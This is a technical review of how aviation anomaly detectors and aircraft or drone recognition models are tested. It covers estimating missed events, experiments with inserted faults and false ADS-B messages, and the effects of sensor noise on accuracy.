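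There is little sign that the prototype was used later. NASA's *Digital Information Platform Services*, updated in June 2026, describes the data stream that fed the prototype, along with models that predict runway assignments and the like, but lists no anomaly detector. NASA's *Digital Information Platform Technical Papers*, a list covering 2022 to 2025, includes no evaluation of the prototype. NASA may have continued the work without publishing it. The same list includes a Houston trial in which a different model made live predictions that nobody acted on. A similar trial of the anomaly detector could have shown how many alarms it raises each day and how many of them experts uphold.

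### Estimating the missed events

If experts review every alarm, or a random sample of alarms, they can estimate precision. Recall also depends on the missed events, which reviewing alarms cannot count because they are all among the unflagged flights. In the Detroit study, experts did not individually review 628 of the 674 landings, so the published results are compatible with a range of recall values. If none of those 628 landings had an event, hybrid LOF's recall was indeed 100%. If 1% did, it missed about six events and its recall was about 81%. If 3% did, it missed about 19 and its recall was about 57%.

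Reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed flights would narrow this range. The next table gives the limits at 95% confidence, assuming that experts find no events in the sample and would have recognised any that were there.

| Flights sampled (of 628) | Most events that could remain | Lowest recall consistent with the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 42% |
| 100 | 17 | 60% |
| 300 | 4 | 86% |

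The sample has to be random. The Detroit experts reviewed the 20 extra flights with the next-highest LOF scores, which is a sensible way to look for events the detector narrowly missed. But this review could not find missed events with low LOF scores.

Having the experts review randomly chosen flights would also show how readily they find something significant in any flight. Suppose they uphold 37% of a detector's alarms. If they would also find something significant in 30% of random flights, the detector has added very little, but if they would do so in only 1%, it is directing them to the right flights. Reviewers who see only alarms cannot make that comparison, and they may mistake a common habit for something specific to the flagged flights.

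When events are rare, experts must review many unflagged flights to find the events a detector missed. In the earlier example of 100,000 approaches with 500 events, a detector with 80% recall leaves 97,610 flights unflagged, and 100 of them contain events. A random sample of 1,000 of these flights would contain about one missed event on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Finding about ten missed events would take nearly 10,000 reviews.

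Analysts can make better use of the reviews by sampling more heavily where they expect misses. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed events are among the 5,000 unflagged flights with the highest anomaly scores. Experts reviewing a random 500 of those flights would find about eight events. Since they reviewed one flight in ten, analysts would multiply by ten to estimate 80 missed events in that group.

The airline would still need a sample from the other 92,610 flights. If experts reviewed 500 of those and found one event, it would represent about 185 events, so the estimate would be very uncertain. If they found none, the upper 95% confidence limit would still be more than 500 missed events.

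## Experiments that insert faults, false messages or noise into flight data

An experimenter who creates an anomaly knows where it is, so counting missed events doesn't require experts to review thousands of unflagged flights. But the results depend on what the experimenter chose to insert. A detector may do well on large, abrupt changes and poorly on the anomalies that occur in real flights.

### Eleven anomalies in simulated approaches

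In 2016, Nanduri and Sherry tested their forecasting networks on 11 anomalies known from earlier research, including a very fast approach, an automatic landing without full flaps and two runway changes. Airlines keep their flight data confidential, so the researchers generated 500 approaches in a flight simulator, 485 of them normal. The test set had one flight for each anomaly and 11 normal flights.

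The networks found nine of the 11 anomalies, eight clearly and one narrowly. Three versions of an earlier method, NASA's Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection, found four, five and six anomalies. The networks found every anomaly the kernel method found, plus one of the runway changes and an anomaly in which the flight director, a display that guides the pilot's steering, was switched off and on. Both methods missed the other runway change and a brief, fast pitch movement.

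The test gives little support for Nanduri and Sherry's view that the networks are more sensitive to short anomalies. They describe two of the anomalies as short, and every method found the one in airspeed and missed the one in pitch.

The networks raised no false alarms, but 11 normal flights are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly flags 24% of normal flights would have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 11.

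### Anomalous flights in the training data

Nanduri and Sherry's simulator produced 15 anomalous flights. Four of them were not in the test, so they were apparently among the 478 training flights, making up less than 1% of the training data. Melnyk, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems*, measured the effect of a much larger share.

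Their model divides a flight into phases, such as a steady descent or a level stretch. Each phase has its own rule for how the sensor readings change:

yₜ = Aₓ yₜ₋₁ + random error

Here yₜ is the list of sensor readings at time t, and Aₓ is a table of weights for phase x. The pilots' switch settings affect when the aircraft moves from one phase to another. At each step, the model estimates how likely each phase is, then revises the estimate once it has the new data. A large revision suggests that something unexpected happened. The flight's anomaly score measures how much the size of these revisions varies, so a few unusually large revisions are enough to make it high.

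To test the effect of contaminated training data, Melnyk and colleagues simulated sets of 100 flights and replaced 5% to 50% of the normal flights with anomalous ones, in which switches changed in unusual ways. They trained the model on each full set and then used it to score the same flights. With 5–15% anomalous flights, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.9 and 0.7, falling as the share rose. At 50%, the model's classifications reversed, and it began to label normal flights as anomalous.

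Anomalies make up about 10% of NASA's public landing data and 33% of its smaller set, so contamination on this scale is realistic for research data. Unstable approaches are about 1–4% of an airline's flights, but they could be much more common at one difficult airport. The simulation may overstate the problem for varied data, because its anomalous flights all had the same kind of anomaly and the model learned the same wrong pattern from each. Anomalies of many different kinds would probably each have less influence.

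### False position messages

In 2017, Habler and Shabtai inserted false ADS-B messages into recorded flights on six routes, with 54 to 80 flights per route. Each attack replaced 70 successive messages. The table shows what share of the windows containing false messages their autoencoder flagged, before any rule about successive windows was applied.

| Attack | What the researchers changed | Windows flagged, by route |
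|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Multiplied the values by random numbers between 0 and 2 | 98–99% |
| Different route | Substituted messages from a flight between Thailand and Uzbekistan | 97–99% |
| Upward drift | Raised the altitude by another 400 feet with each message | 37–59% |
| Downward drift | Lowered it by another 400 feet with each message | 45–65% |

The detector found every attack, even when it needed 15 successive high scores to raise an alarm. That setting also gave the fewest false alarms. The low figures for drift partly reflect slow detection. A window of 15 messages overlaps a 70-message attack in 84 positions. On the route from San Francisco to Washington, the detector took about 31 messages to react to a downward drift. If it missed the first 31 of the 84 windows and flagged the rest, it would flag 63%, which is the published figure for that route.

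Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, tested much subtler drifts, adding 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of groundspeed or one degree of heading with each successive report. The reports were about 10 seconds apart, so the false altitude changed by roughly 490 feet per minute, an ordinary rate of climb.

The researchers trained two models to forecast normal traffic, then trained them further on labelled examples of each attack. The better model uses an xLSTM, a newer form of LSTM with a larger memory, and the other is a transformer.

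| Model | Attacks | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | Known | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Transformer | Known | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| xLSTM | New | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Transformer | New | 5.5% | 8.0% |

In the new attack, the aircraft's reported position froze and its speed dropped to zero. This attack is the more informative test, because the known attacks were generated the same way in training and testing. The miss rates for the new attack may also be too low. The xLSTM's published recall of 91.2% implies a miss rate of 8.8%, and the transformer's recall of 84.2% implies 15.8%.

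Ngamboé and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.2% for an autoencoder they tested for comparison. This is probably an error, since the autoencoder's precision and recall imply a rate of about 11% on a test set in which half the flights were under attack. The xLSTM therefore had far fewer false alarms than the autoencoder, but it had the advantage of labelled attacks.

Even the xLSTM's false-alarm rate of 1.2% could be too high for air traffic control. If one message sequence in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 8% of the xLSTM's alarms would point to real attacks.

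The xLSTM took 7.26 seconds to classify a message, compared with 2.1 seconds for the transformer. Ngamboé and colleagues note that 7.26 seconds is within the 5 to 12 seconds a rotating radar takes to update, but may be too slow for busy airspace. The 7.26 seconds includes only computing time. The model also needs 50 reports, which cover about eight minutes at 10-second intervals, and an attack that had just begun would affect only the last few.

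### Deliberate failures on a drone

In *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) made parts of a real fixed-wing drone with a two-metre wingspan fail in flight. A safety pilot could take control at any time. Of the 22 test flights, 17 had a failure, such as a stuck rudder or a complete loss of engine power, and five had none.

The detector learns during the flight how the drone's roll and pitch follow the autopilot's commands, which takes at least eight seconds of data. After that, it raises an alarm if its prediction error is more than 4.5 standard deviations from the average.

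The detector raised two false alarms and missed two failures. One flight counted as both a false alarm and a miss because the alarm came before the failure. Precision and recall were both 15 out of 17, or 88%. The detector took two seconds on average to react to a failure, and 5.6 seconds at most.

Two false alarms in 29 minutes of flying is about four an hour, which would be a lot for a safety pilot or an autopilot that had to respond to each one. Errors that follow a bell curve exceed the threshold of 4.5 standard deviations only about seven times in a million, but the detector checks four signals about 25 times a second. If the errors were independent, this many checks alone would produce a false alarm about every 24 minutes.

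Keipour and colleagues assume that failures are abrupt and warn that their method may not detect gradual ones. They tested it only on engine and control-surface failures, although they describe it as suitable for sensor faults too.

### Actuators and engines in 2026

*Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* describes an experiment that inserted faults into an actuator on a test bench and checked its pressure and temperature readings. The detector's precision was 96–100% and its recall was 90.2–99.6%, so it missed between 0.4% and 9.8% of the anomalies. The other detectors in the comparison did far worse. A plain autoencoder, for instance, had a recall of 25%.

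The researchers labelled a reading anomalous if it was more than three or four standard deviations above the normal average, regardless of whether they had inserted a fault at that time. A one-line rule with the same limit would score 100%, so these results are weaker evidence of fault detection than they seem. Every low reading was labelled normal, so a leak that reduced the pressure would not count as an anomaly. The researchers warn that the labels may also miss slow degradation within the normal range.

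*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* uses data from a NASA simulator of jet engines that gradually wear out. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the first 85% of each engine's life and counted the last 10% as degraded. The table gives their results for the four datasets, converted to error rates per window.

| Dataset | Operating conditions | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision |
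|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 1 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| FD003 | 1 | 3.7% | 0% | 24% |
| FD002 | 6 | 1.8% | 20.1% | 37% |
| FD004 | 6 | 1.5% | 27.5% | 34% |

The detector missed far more when the engines ran under six operating conditions instead of one. Changes in conditions also alter the sensor readings, which makes wear harder to recognise. The researchers tried to remove this effect by predicting each reading from the conditions and subtracting the prediction, but some of it remained.

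Most alarms in all four datasets were false, mainly because only about 1% of the windows had the "degraded" label. The researchers accept this because a missed fault could be catastrophic, while a false alarm leads only to an inspection or further tests. Some of the false alarms may also be early warnings. If an engine began to wear noticeably after 88% of its life, a correct alarm at that point would count as false, because the label starts only at 90%.

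### How noise enters flight data

The researchers in the engine study warn that a sensor glitch can cause a brief false alarm on a healthy engine. Other faults in the data can make a real event look normal. The table gives invented examples of both.

| Problem | How it can cause a false alarm | How it can hide an event |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The threshold was set on less noisy data | The airline raises the threshold to suit its noisiest aircraft |
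| Bias, a constant offset | Airspeed reads 10 knots too high | Airspeed reads 10 knots too low on a fast approach |
| Stuck value | Altitude freezes while the aircraft descends | Airspeed freezes just before the aircraft speeds up |
| Missing values | Software fills the gap with zeros | Software draws a straight line across a gap that contains the event |
| Resampling, which changes how often values appear | Two variables end up a few seconds out of step | A short peak falls between the values that remain |
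| Satellite-navigation interference | The reported position jumps | The false positions follow a believable path |

Random error affects every flight's score. An autoencoder's short code has no room for random variation, so the model leaves most of it out of the rebuilt flight. The average squared error therefore rises by roughly the variance of the noise:

score with noise ≈ score without noise + σ²

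Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on the same scale as the data. Suppose ordinary flights score 4 and the threshold is 8. If an aircraft's sensors add noise with a variance (σ²) of 4, its ordinary flights score about 8, and roughly half of them raise false alarms. Raising the threshold to 12 would stop most of these. But on an aircraft with little sensor noise, an event that adds 6 to the score would raise it to only 10, which is above the old threshold but below the new one, so the event would go undetected. Setting separate thresholds for aircraft with low and high sensor noise would avoid this.

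A bias is harder to deal with than random noise because it doesn't average out over time. A model that compares two airspeed sensors may detect a bias in one of them, but not the same bias in both. The same applies to a gain error, in which a reading is wrong by a fixed percentage.

Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) note in *UAV-SEAD* that earlier researchers singled out stuck sensors and slow drift as particularly challenging. A stuck reading may even be easier for a forecasting model to predict than a normal one, because the value does not change. The error becomes large only if the model predicts a change, for example because the other variables show that the aircraft is descending.

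Resampling may explain why the networks missed a brief pitch movement in the 2016 test. Nanduri and Sherry recorded their simulated flights twice a second, but they describe giving the networks one set of readings every two seconds. If that description is right, the networks received only a quarter of the recorded data, and much of the movement could have fallen between readings.

Interference with satellite navigation can cause missing positions by drowning out the signals (jamming), or false positions by replacing them with false signals (spoofing). *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) proposes looking for abrupt inconsistencies in the positions aircraft broadcast. This method suits sudden jumps, but a gradual shift would probably be harder to detect, as it was in the tests with false messages.

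*C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes a GPS spoofing attack that rebroadcasts genuine satellite signals after a delay, so the receiver calculates a wrong position without detecting anything unusual in the signal. Spoofing can also corrupt the aircraft's inertial reference system, which tracks motion with its own sensors but takes periodic updates from GPS. The two systems may then agree on the wrong position, and a detector that compares them would miss the error.

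To solve this, the researchers also check the strength of the satellite signals. Genuine signals come from different parts of the sky, so their strengths change by different amounts when the antenna turns. The strengths of spoofed signals change in an unnaturally similar way. Airline flight data may not include signal strength, so an analyst might be unable to make this check after the flight.

An alarm caused by interference can be correct but unrelated to how the crew flew, as with the faulty angle-of-attack readings in the airline study.

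### Adding noise to an aircraft power system

Guzman, Babiceanu and Peköz (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances*, measured how a classifier's accuracy falls as noise increases. They simulated an electrical system modelled on the Boeing 787's and trained a small convolutional network to tell apart 21 conditions, including normal operation, voltage dips, and short circuits in the generator. Each recording has 1,000 samples and lasts about 30 milliseconds.

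The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the signal with the power of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

The researchers added random noise to the test recordings at several levels.

| SNR | Signal power divided by noise power | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 | 96.93% |
| 10 dB | 10 | 96.04% |
| 5 dB | 3.2 | 92.74% |
| 2.5 dB | 1.8 | 86.55% |
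| 0 dB | 1 | 71.26% |

Accuracy barely changed between 20 dB and 10 dB, then fell faster and faster. At 0 dB, the network made about nine times as many errors as at 20 dB, but it still did far better than random guessing, which would be correct about 5% of the time. Guzman and colleagues give only accuracy at each noise level, so we cannot tell which of the extra errors were false alarms, missed faults or one fault mistaken for another.

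The training data already contained this kind of random noise, so the network had learned to handle it. A network trained on clean signals might do much worse. The researchers also started with only 100 simulated recordings of each condition and expanded them to 3,500, mostly by making altered copies. They did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, so nearly every test recording probably had near-copies in the training set. Guzman and colleagues acknowledge that this can make results look too good, and that tolerance of added noise does not replace a test on independent recordings.

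Without the extra noise, miss rates for the 21 conditions ranged from 0.29% to 8.29%. The highest figure is for normal operation, so it is really a false-alarm rate. The network assigned 58 of the 700 normal recordings to some other condition, but classified only about 49 of the other 14,000 recordings as normal. A monitor that checked consecutive 30-millisecond recordings would misclassify normal operation nearly three times a second, so it would need to combine results over time before issuing a warning.

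Random noise would probably be a bigger problem in landing data. Averaging n independent samples reduces the noise by a factor of √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 samples. A five-second event recorded once a second has only five samples, so averaging would reduce the noise by a factor of 2.2. The experiment also did not test sensor bias, stuck values or long gaps, which averaging does not remove.

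### Inserted and natural anomalies

Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) collected 1,396 logs from real drone flights, totalling 52 hours in the air, and inserted no faults. The anomalies are errors in the drone's estimate of its position, orientation or speed. Experts labelled them by comparing the autopilot's estimates with what the drone actually did. The table gives the counts from their *Dataset Card for UAV-SEAD*.

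| Label | Flights | Time with an anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | None |
| Mechanical or electrical | 47 | 13 minutes |
| External position | 197 | 77 minutes |
| Global position | 41 | 36 minutes |
| Altitude | 78 | 26 minutes |
| Uncategorised | 141 | Not given |

The counts add up to eight more than 1,396, perhaps because some flights have more than one kind of anomaly.

Inserted anomalies may be easier to find than natural ones, partly because experimenters often make them very large. In Habler and Shabtai's random-noise attack, an aircraft at 35,000 feet could report any altitude from zero to 70,000 feet. In their route attack, an aircraft flying between Tel Aviv and London would suddenly report that it was in Asia. A simple limit on how far an aircraft can travel between two messages would catch this jump without machine learning.

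Inserted anomalies can also break relationships that real manoeuvres preserve. Ngamboé and colleagues changed one variable at a time, so the reported altitude could rise steadily while the reported vertical speed stayed at zero. In a real climb or descent, both change. An autoencoder is good at detecting broken relationships, so a high score on such a test is better evidence that it can detect false data than that it can detect unsafe flying.

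The normal flights in these tests may also be unusually uniform. Nanduri and Sherry simulated one type of aircraft approaching one airport. An airline's ordinary flights vary more, which raises the anomaly scores of some safe flights and makes real events harder to distinguish.

Melnyk and colleagues also tried their method on real flights, with more modest results. They scored 20,000 unlabelled flights to one airport, 61 of which had a go-around. The 100 highest-scoring flights included only 19 of the go-arounds. The researchers list another 30 events among the 100, such as high speed on approach, late retraction of the landing gear and unusual switch changes, so about half of the 100 had a recognised anomaly. The kernel method's top 100 included 17 go-arounds. These figures are not directly comparable with the ROC areas from the simulations, but they show that many real events can fall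 outside the short list an analyst has time to review.

Experimenters can control how hard an inserted anomaly is to detect. For example, they can reduce a drift from 400 feet per message to 82 and then to 10, and find the point at which the detector starts to miss it. They cannot control natural anomalies this way, and reproducing a dangerous one in flight could cause an accident.

Natural anomalies are also harder to label than inserted faults, whose type and starting time the experimenter knows. About 10% of the drone logs remain uncategorised. About a quarter of the logs in Kabaoglu and Sariel's dataset contain a natural anomaly, although they estimate that it may take hundreds of flights to encounter one. A detector's precision would therefore probably be much higher on these logs than in everyday use.

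## Aircraft recognition when the sensor signal is noisy

Noise in recorded flight parameters can make a detector misjudge how an aircraft was flown. Recognition models instead identify the type of aircraft from a colour photograph, an infrared (heat) image, a radar return, a sound recording or a track. They score each type on a fixed list and output the one with the highest score.

Researchers have tested recognition with noisy signals on small drones, birds and simulated military aircraft. These experiments show how recognition fails, but we cannot use them to estimate how often it would fail for airliners.

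### Why noise hurts recognition

Sensor noise does most harm to the recognition of aircraft types that are already hard to tell apart. Suppose a model distinguishes two types by their measured length, which averages 20 metres for one and 22 metres for the other. Measurements of each type follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The best dividing line, 21 metres, gives the wrong answer 16% of the time. If the sensor adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the spread grows to 1.4 metres and the error rate rises to 24%. For two types that differ by 10 metres, the same noise would raise the error rate only to about 0.02%.

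Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, measured how noise in photographs affects neural networks' ability to identify 200 bird species, many of which look alike. Setting 4% of the pixel values to zero was barely visible to the human eye, but it cut accuracy by 20% for two networks and 10% for a third.

A network trained on clean images can lose more accuracy than the example of the two lengths suggests. That example assumes the best possible rule for the noisy data, but the network has learned a rule for clean images. Noise creates patterns that were absent from the training data, such as sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, and the network may respond to them unpredictably.

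The model's stated confidence may not reveal the problem. Many models turn their scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in type i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score for type i, and the sum covers every type on the list. The model's confidence depends only on the differences between scores. If two types score 9 and 5, the model is 98% confident in the first. If noise lowers the scores to 4 and 0, its confidence is still 98%, although the data now match both types much less closely.

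Rodner and colleagues also found that very faint noise greatly changed a network's scores for some images that it classified confidently without noise. These images tended to show low-contrast objects.

### Recognising aircraft from their tracks

*Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* (Aung, Muralles and Stein, 2025) identifies drones by how they move. Its neural network takes in 12 numbers describing a drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation, and predicts how those numbers are changing. It makes this prediction three times, assuming in turn that the drone is a quadcopter, a fixed-wing aircraft and a helicopter. The method then chooses the type that gives the smallest prediction error.

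The researchers trained the network on clean simulated 10-second flights and tested it on another 300. They then added Gaussian noise (random errors drawn from a bell curve) to the 12 numbers and their rates of change. The table gives recall for each type. Helicopter recall, for example, is the share of helicopters that the network identified correctly.

| Noise in the 12 numbers / in their rates of change | Accuracy | Quadcopter recall | Fixed-wing recall | Helicopter recall |
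|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 3% / 5% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 5% / 10% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| 10% / 15% | 77% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| 15% / 20% | 60% | 100% | 53% | 27% |

Aung and colleagues treat accuracy above 75% as reliable. The network meets that standard at the 10% / 15% noise level, even though it misidentified more than two thirds of the helicopters. It classified nearly all of the misidentified helicopters as quadcopters, which hover and climb in much the same way. At the highest noise level, a "quadcopter" answer was right only 46% of the time, while a "helicopter" answer was still always right. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, which matters to anyone acting on the answer.

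Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, tested a system for combat aircraft on eight types of target, including airliners, bombers, helicopters and missiles. The system uses simulated tracks and each target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar. Three classifiers each assess every second of the track. The system combines their outputs using Dempster-Shafer theory and updates the result as the track continues.

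The researchers added two kinds of noise to the test data. Additive Gaussian noise shifts every input by a random amount. Multiplicative noise changes each input by a random percentage, so inputs near zero hardly change. The noise level is the standard deviation of these changes, measured on the scaled inputs for additive noise and as a fraction of each input for multiplicative noise.

| Noise level | Accuracy with additive noise | Accuracy with multiplicative noise |
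|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| 0.2 | 86.8% | 87.4% |
| 0.3 | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| 0.5 | 82.1% | 86.6% |
| 0.6 | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| 0.7 | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Accuracy fell slowly at first, probably in part because the system combines several classifiers and up to 20 seconds of data. But the system can also output a pair of similar types, such as "bomber or airliner", which Bhutia and colleagues count as correct if it includes the true type. This makes these figures higher than they would be if the system always had to output a single type.

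The simulated aircraft also limit what the test can show. Airliners and bombers flew at 75 to 105 metres per second (about 146 to 204 knots), far below an airliner's cruising speed. Real tracks would vary much more than the simulated ones.

A further stage of the system classifies the target as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. Its accuracy fell from 93.2% without noise to 87.2% at an additive noise level of 0.3, while the accuracy of aircraft type recognition fell by less than two percentage points. Testing only the recognition stage would have missed most of the effect on the final output.

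### Sound and radar

*Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (Ganganath, Sankalpa and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that detects drones and identifies their type. The researchers recorded four types of drone outdoors with a radar and a directional microphone, then added Gaussian noise to produce several signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs).

| SNR | Detection, sound only | Type, sound only | Detection, both sensors | Type, both sensors |
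|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 99.9% | 84.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 dB | 96.7% | 39.5% | 99.9% | 59.7% |
| 18 dB | 91.3% | 32.0% | 97.2% | 58.4% |
| 12 dB | 87.4% | 27.7% | 95.9% | 49.9% |
| 6 dB | 77.8% | 25.3% | 93.6% | 39.1% |

Noise impaired recognition of a drone's type much more than detection of its presence. At 6 dB, the sound-only network identified the type correctly 25% of the time, the same as random guessing among four types. Two of the four were versions of the same model, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro, and probably sound very similar.

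Most of the drop in performance had already occurred at 24 dB, where the signal has about 250 times the power of the noise. The aircraft power-system classifier described earlier was still 97% accurate at 20 dB, but it had been trained on noisy signals. Ganganath and colleagues do not mention training with added noise, so unfamiliar noise may explain much of the drop.

These detection scores do not separate false alarms from missed drones. They may also be less impressive than they look, because always answering "drone" would be right 77% of the time if the test set had the same mix as the recordings. On a balanced test set, that answer would be right only half the time.

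### Colour and infrared images

A distant drone can look much like a bird on camera. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, studied this problem with 32,040 pairs of colour and infrared frames filmed from the ground. Most of the birds and drones are only 8 to 16 pixels across. The researchers measured how much the images of birds and drones overlap and how noise changes the overlap, but did not train a detector.

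They cut out each target, convert it to a greyscale image of 24 by 24 pixels, and summarise that image with eight numbers that capture its main variations. They then fit one bell curve in eight dimensions to the birds and another to the drones. If birds and drones are equally common and really do follow these curves, the error rate of the best possible classifier using the eight numbers has an upper bound:

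best error rate ≤ ½ × e^(−D)

D is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero when the curves are identical and grows as they separate. The bound is therefore 0.5 for identical curves and approaches zero as the overlap disappears.

The actual error rate can be well below the bound. In the example of the two aircraft lengths, D is 0.5 without noise, so the bound is 0.30, but the best rule is wrong only 16% of the time. The bound also doesn't give the accuracy of a real detector, which would have to find the target in the frame first and could use more than eight numbers.

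The table gives the bounds for clean images and for the strongest of five levels of each corruption. A higher number means more overlap.

| Corruption | Strongest level | Colour | Infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 40 on a 0–255 brightness scale | 0.329 | 0.198 |
| Speckle (noise proportional to brightness) | Standard deviation of 40% | 0.375 | 0.222 |
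| Salt-and-pepper (random black and white pixels) | 8% of pixels | 0.321 | 0.189 |
| Gaussian blur | Standard deviation of 5.5 pixels | 0.186 | 0.204 |
| Uneven illumination | Field strength of 0.70 | 0.304 | 0.245 |
| Motion blur | 25 pixels long | 0.222 | 0.215 |
| Camera instability | Shifts up to 15 pixels, rotation up to 8° | 0.224 | 0.224 |

The three kinds of random noise more than doubled the bound for colour images but raised it by at most about 37% for infrared. Blur and camera movement affected colour and infrared much more equally, so infrared is not always the more robust choice. Slight blurring even reduced the overlap in colour images, perhaps by removing irrelevant detail.

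Raghavan and colleagues added strong simulated noise. Even their mildest Gaussian level is about 17 times the noise they estimated in the clean colour frames and 8 times the noise in the clean infrared frames. They also added equally strong noise to both types of frame, whereas two real cameras would rarely be equally noisy.

Classifiers can tolerate mild noise when the image is large and sharp. Sabziyan Varnousfaderani, Shihab and King (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety*, tested bird-species classifiers on images of 512 by 512 pixels. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut accuracy from 97.6% to 94.4% for large birds, from 96.3% to 95% for medium ones and from 92.9% to 88.6% for small ones. The study reports accuracy of about 60% at a standard deviation of 0.4, but its figures for the three bird sizes are the same as those it gives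 for heavy rain, so one set is probably a copying error.

The best model for clean images may not be the best for noisy ones. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) ranked models that classify scenes in satellite and aerial images. The model that ranked first under Gaussian noise was not among the top five on clean images, and a different model ranked first in fog, rain and snow. Rankings for object detection were much more stable.

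### Training with noise

The most direct remedy is to include noisy examples in the training data. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, including planes, cars and cats (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, 2026). They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the training images and repeated each experiment ten times.

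A network trained only on clean images was about 25% accurate on images with salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of their pixels. When 10–20% of the training images were noisy, accuracy on noisy images rose to about 91%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from about 92% to 91%, even when a larger share of the training images was noisy.

Blur was harder to deal with. At the strongest blur level, accuracy on blurred images rose from about 20% to more than 80% with the same share of corrupted training images, but training on more blurred images cut accuracy on clean ones by around 20%. For Gaussian noise, corrupting as little as 5% of the training images brought a substantial gain, and accuracy on clean images fell mainly when the noise was strong and much of the training set was noisy.

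These gains were measured on networks tested with the same kind and strength of noise they were trained on. An operator who trains a model with Gaussian noise cannot assume it will work in fog or with a dirty lens. CIFAR-10 also has only one class for planes, so the networks never had to distinguish between aircraft types.

Rodner and colleagues found a similar trade-off with bird species, where the classes are more alike. Randomly removing 10% of the input values during training greatly improved accuracy on noisy images but lowered it on clean ones. Lightly smoothing the test images helped once more than 2% of pixels were corrupted, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images, and stronger smoothing removed too much useful detail. Either method could therefore reduce overall accuracy for an airport camera that usually produces clear pictures.

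### Combining sensors

A second sensor can help when its errors differ from those of the first. In the drone experiment at 6 dB, adding radar to sound raised detection accuracy from 78% to 94%, but accuracy in identifying the type rose only from 25% to 39%.

It is not clear whether Ganganath and colleagues also added noise to the radar data. If they added it only to the sound, the combined system always had one clean sensor, so the test gives little evidence of how it would perform in conditions that degrade both.

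The perfect scores without noise also call for some caution. Radar alone identified the type only 16% of the time, worse than guessing, yet adding it to sound raised accuracy from 84% to 100%. The two may be more informative together, but the test may also have been too easy. Each radar recording has 256 frames and lasts about ten seconds, so the 2,048 samples of each drone could come from as few as eight recordings. If the researchers split the samples at random, the training and test sets would contain nearly identical samples from the same flights.

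Raghavan and colleagues checked more carefully whether a second camera helps. For targets 12 to 16 pixels across, the overlap bound was 0.148 for colour, 0.198 for infrared and 0.046 for both together. However, the combination used 16 numbers, while each camera alone used eight. With eight numbers in total, four from each camera, the bound was 0.140, barely better than colour alone.

Duplicating the eight colour numbers adds no information, yet it lowered the bound to 0.127, so part of the apparent gain comes from the calculation itself. The combined figure of 0.046 is still far lower, so infrared probably adds something useful, but we cannot say how much.

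Combining cameras also requires their images to line up. In 16% of the 264 image pairs that the researchers could check, the estimated offset between the images was larger than the target itself. When they shifted the infrared images by up to 12 more pixels in each direction, the advantage of using both cameras shrank by about 16%. Misalignment might affect a detector more if it has to match the two views of a tiny target by itself.

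### Declining to answer

A model can also give no aircraft type when its confidence is low. This should reduce wrong answers, but it leaves some aircraft unidentified, so a fair test must report both the share of cases without an answer and the error rate on the rest.

Aung and colleagues list the confidence scores for 12 of their clean test flights. The one wrong answer had a confidence of 50.1%. Rejecting all answers with a confidence below 61% would have removed that error, but also five correct answers, including those for all three quadcopters in the list. They give no confidence scores for the noisy flights, where such a threshold would matter most.

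Bhutia and colleagues' system can express doubt more informatively by giving a paired answer, such as "bomber or airliner" or "civilian or military helicopter", and waiting for more data. Their method misclassified a bomber in 251 one-second windows, compared with 475 for standard Dempster-Shafer merging, and raised overall accuracy from 85% to 88%. Some of that improvement comes from counting paired answers as correct. The answer "bomber or airliner" rules out a missile, but it is of little use to a pilot who needs to know which of the two the target is.

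An image may also show an aircraft that is not among the model's known types. In *Intelligent Known and Novel Aircraft Recognition*, Saeed, Atif and colleagues (2024) describe a system that converts each satellite image into a list of numbers, so that images of the same type lie close together. If a new image is too far from all the known examples, the system labels the aircraft "novel". It separated known from novel types with an F1 score of 0.936.

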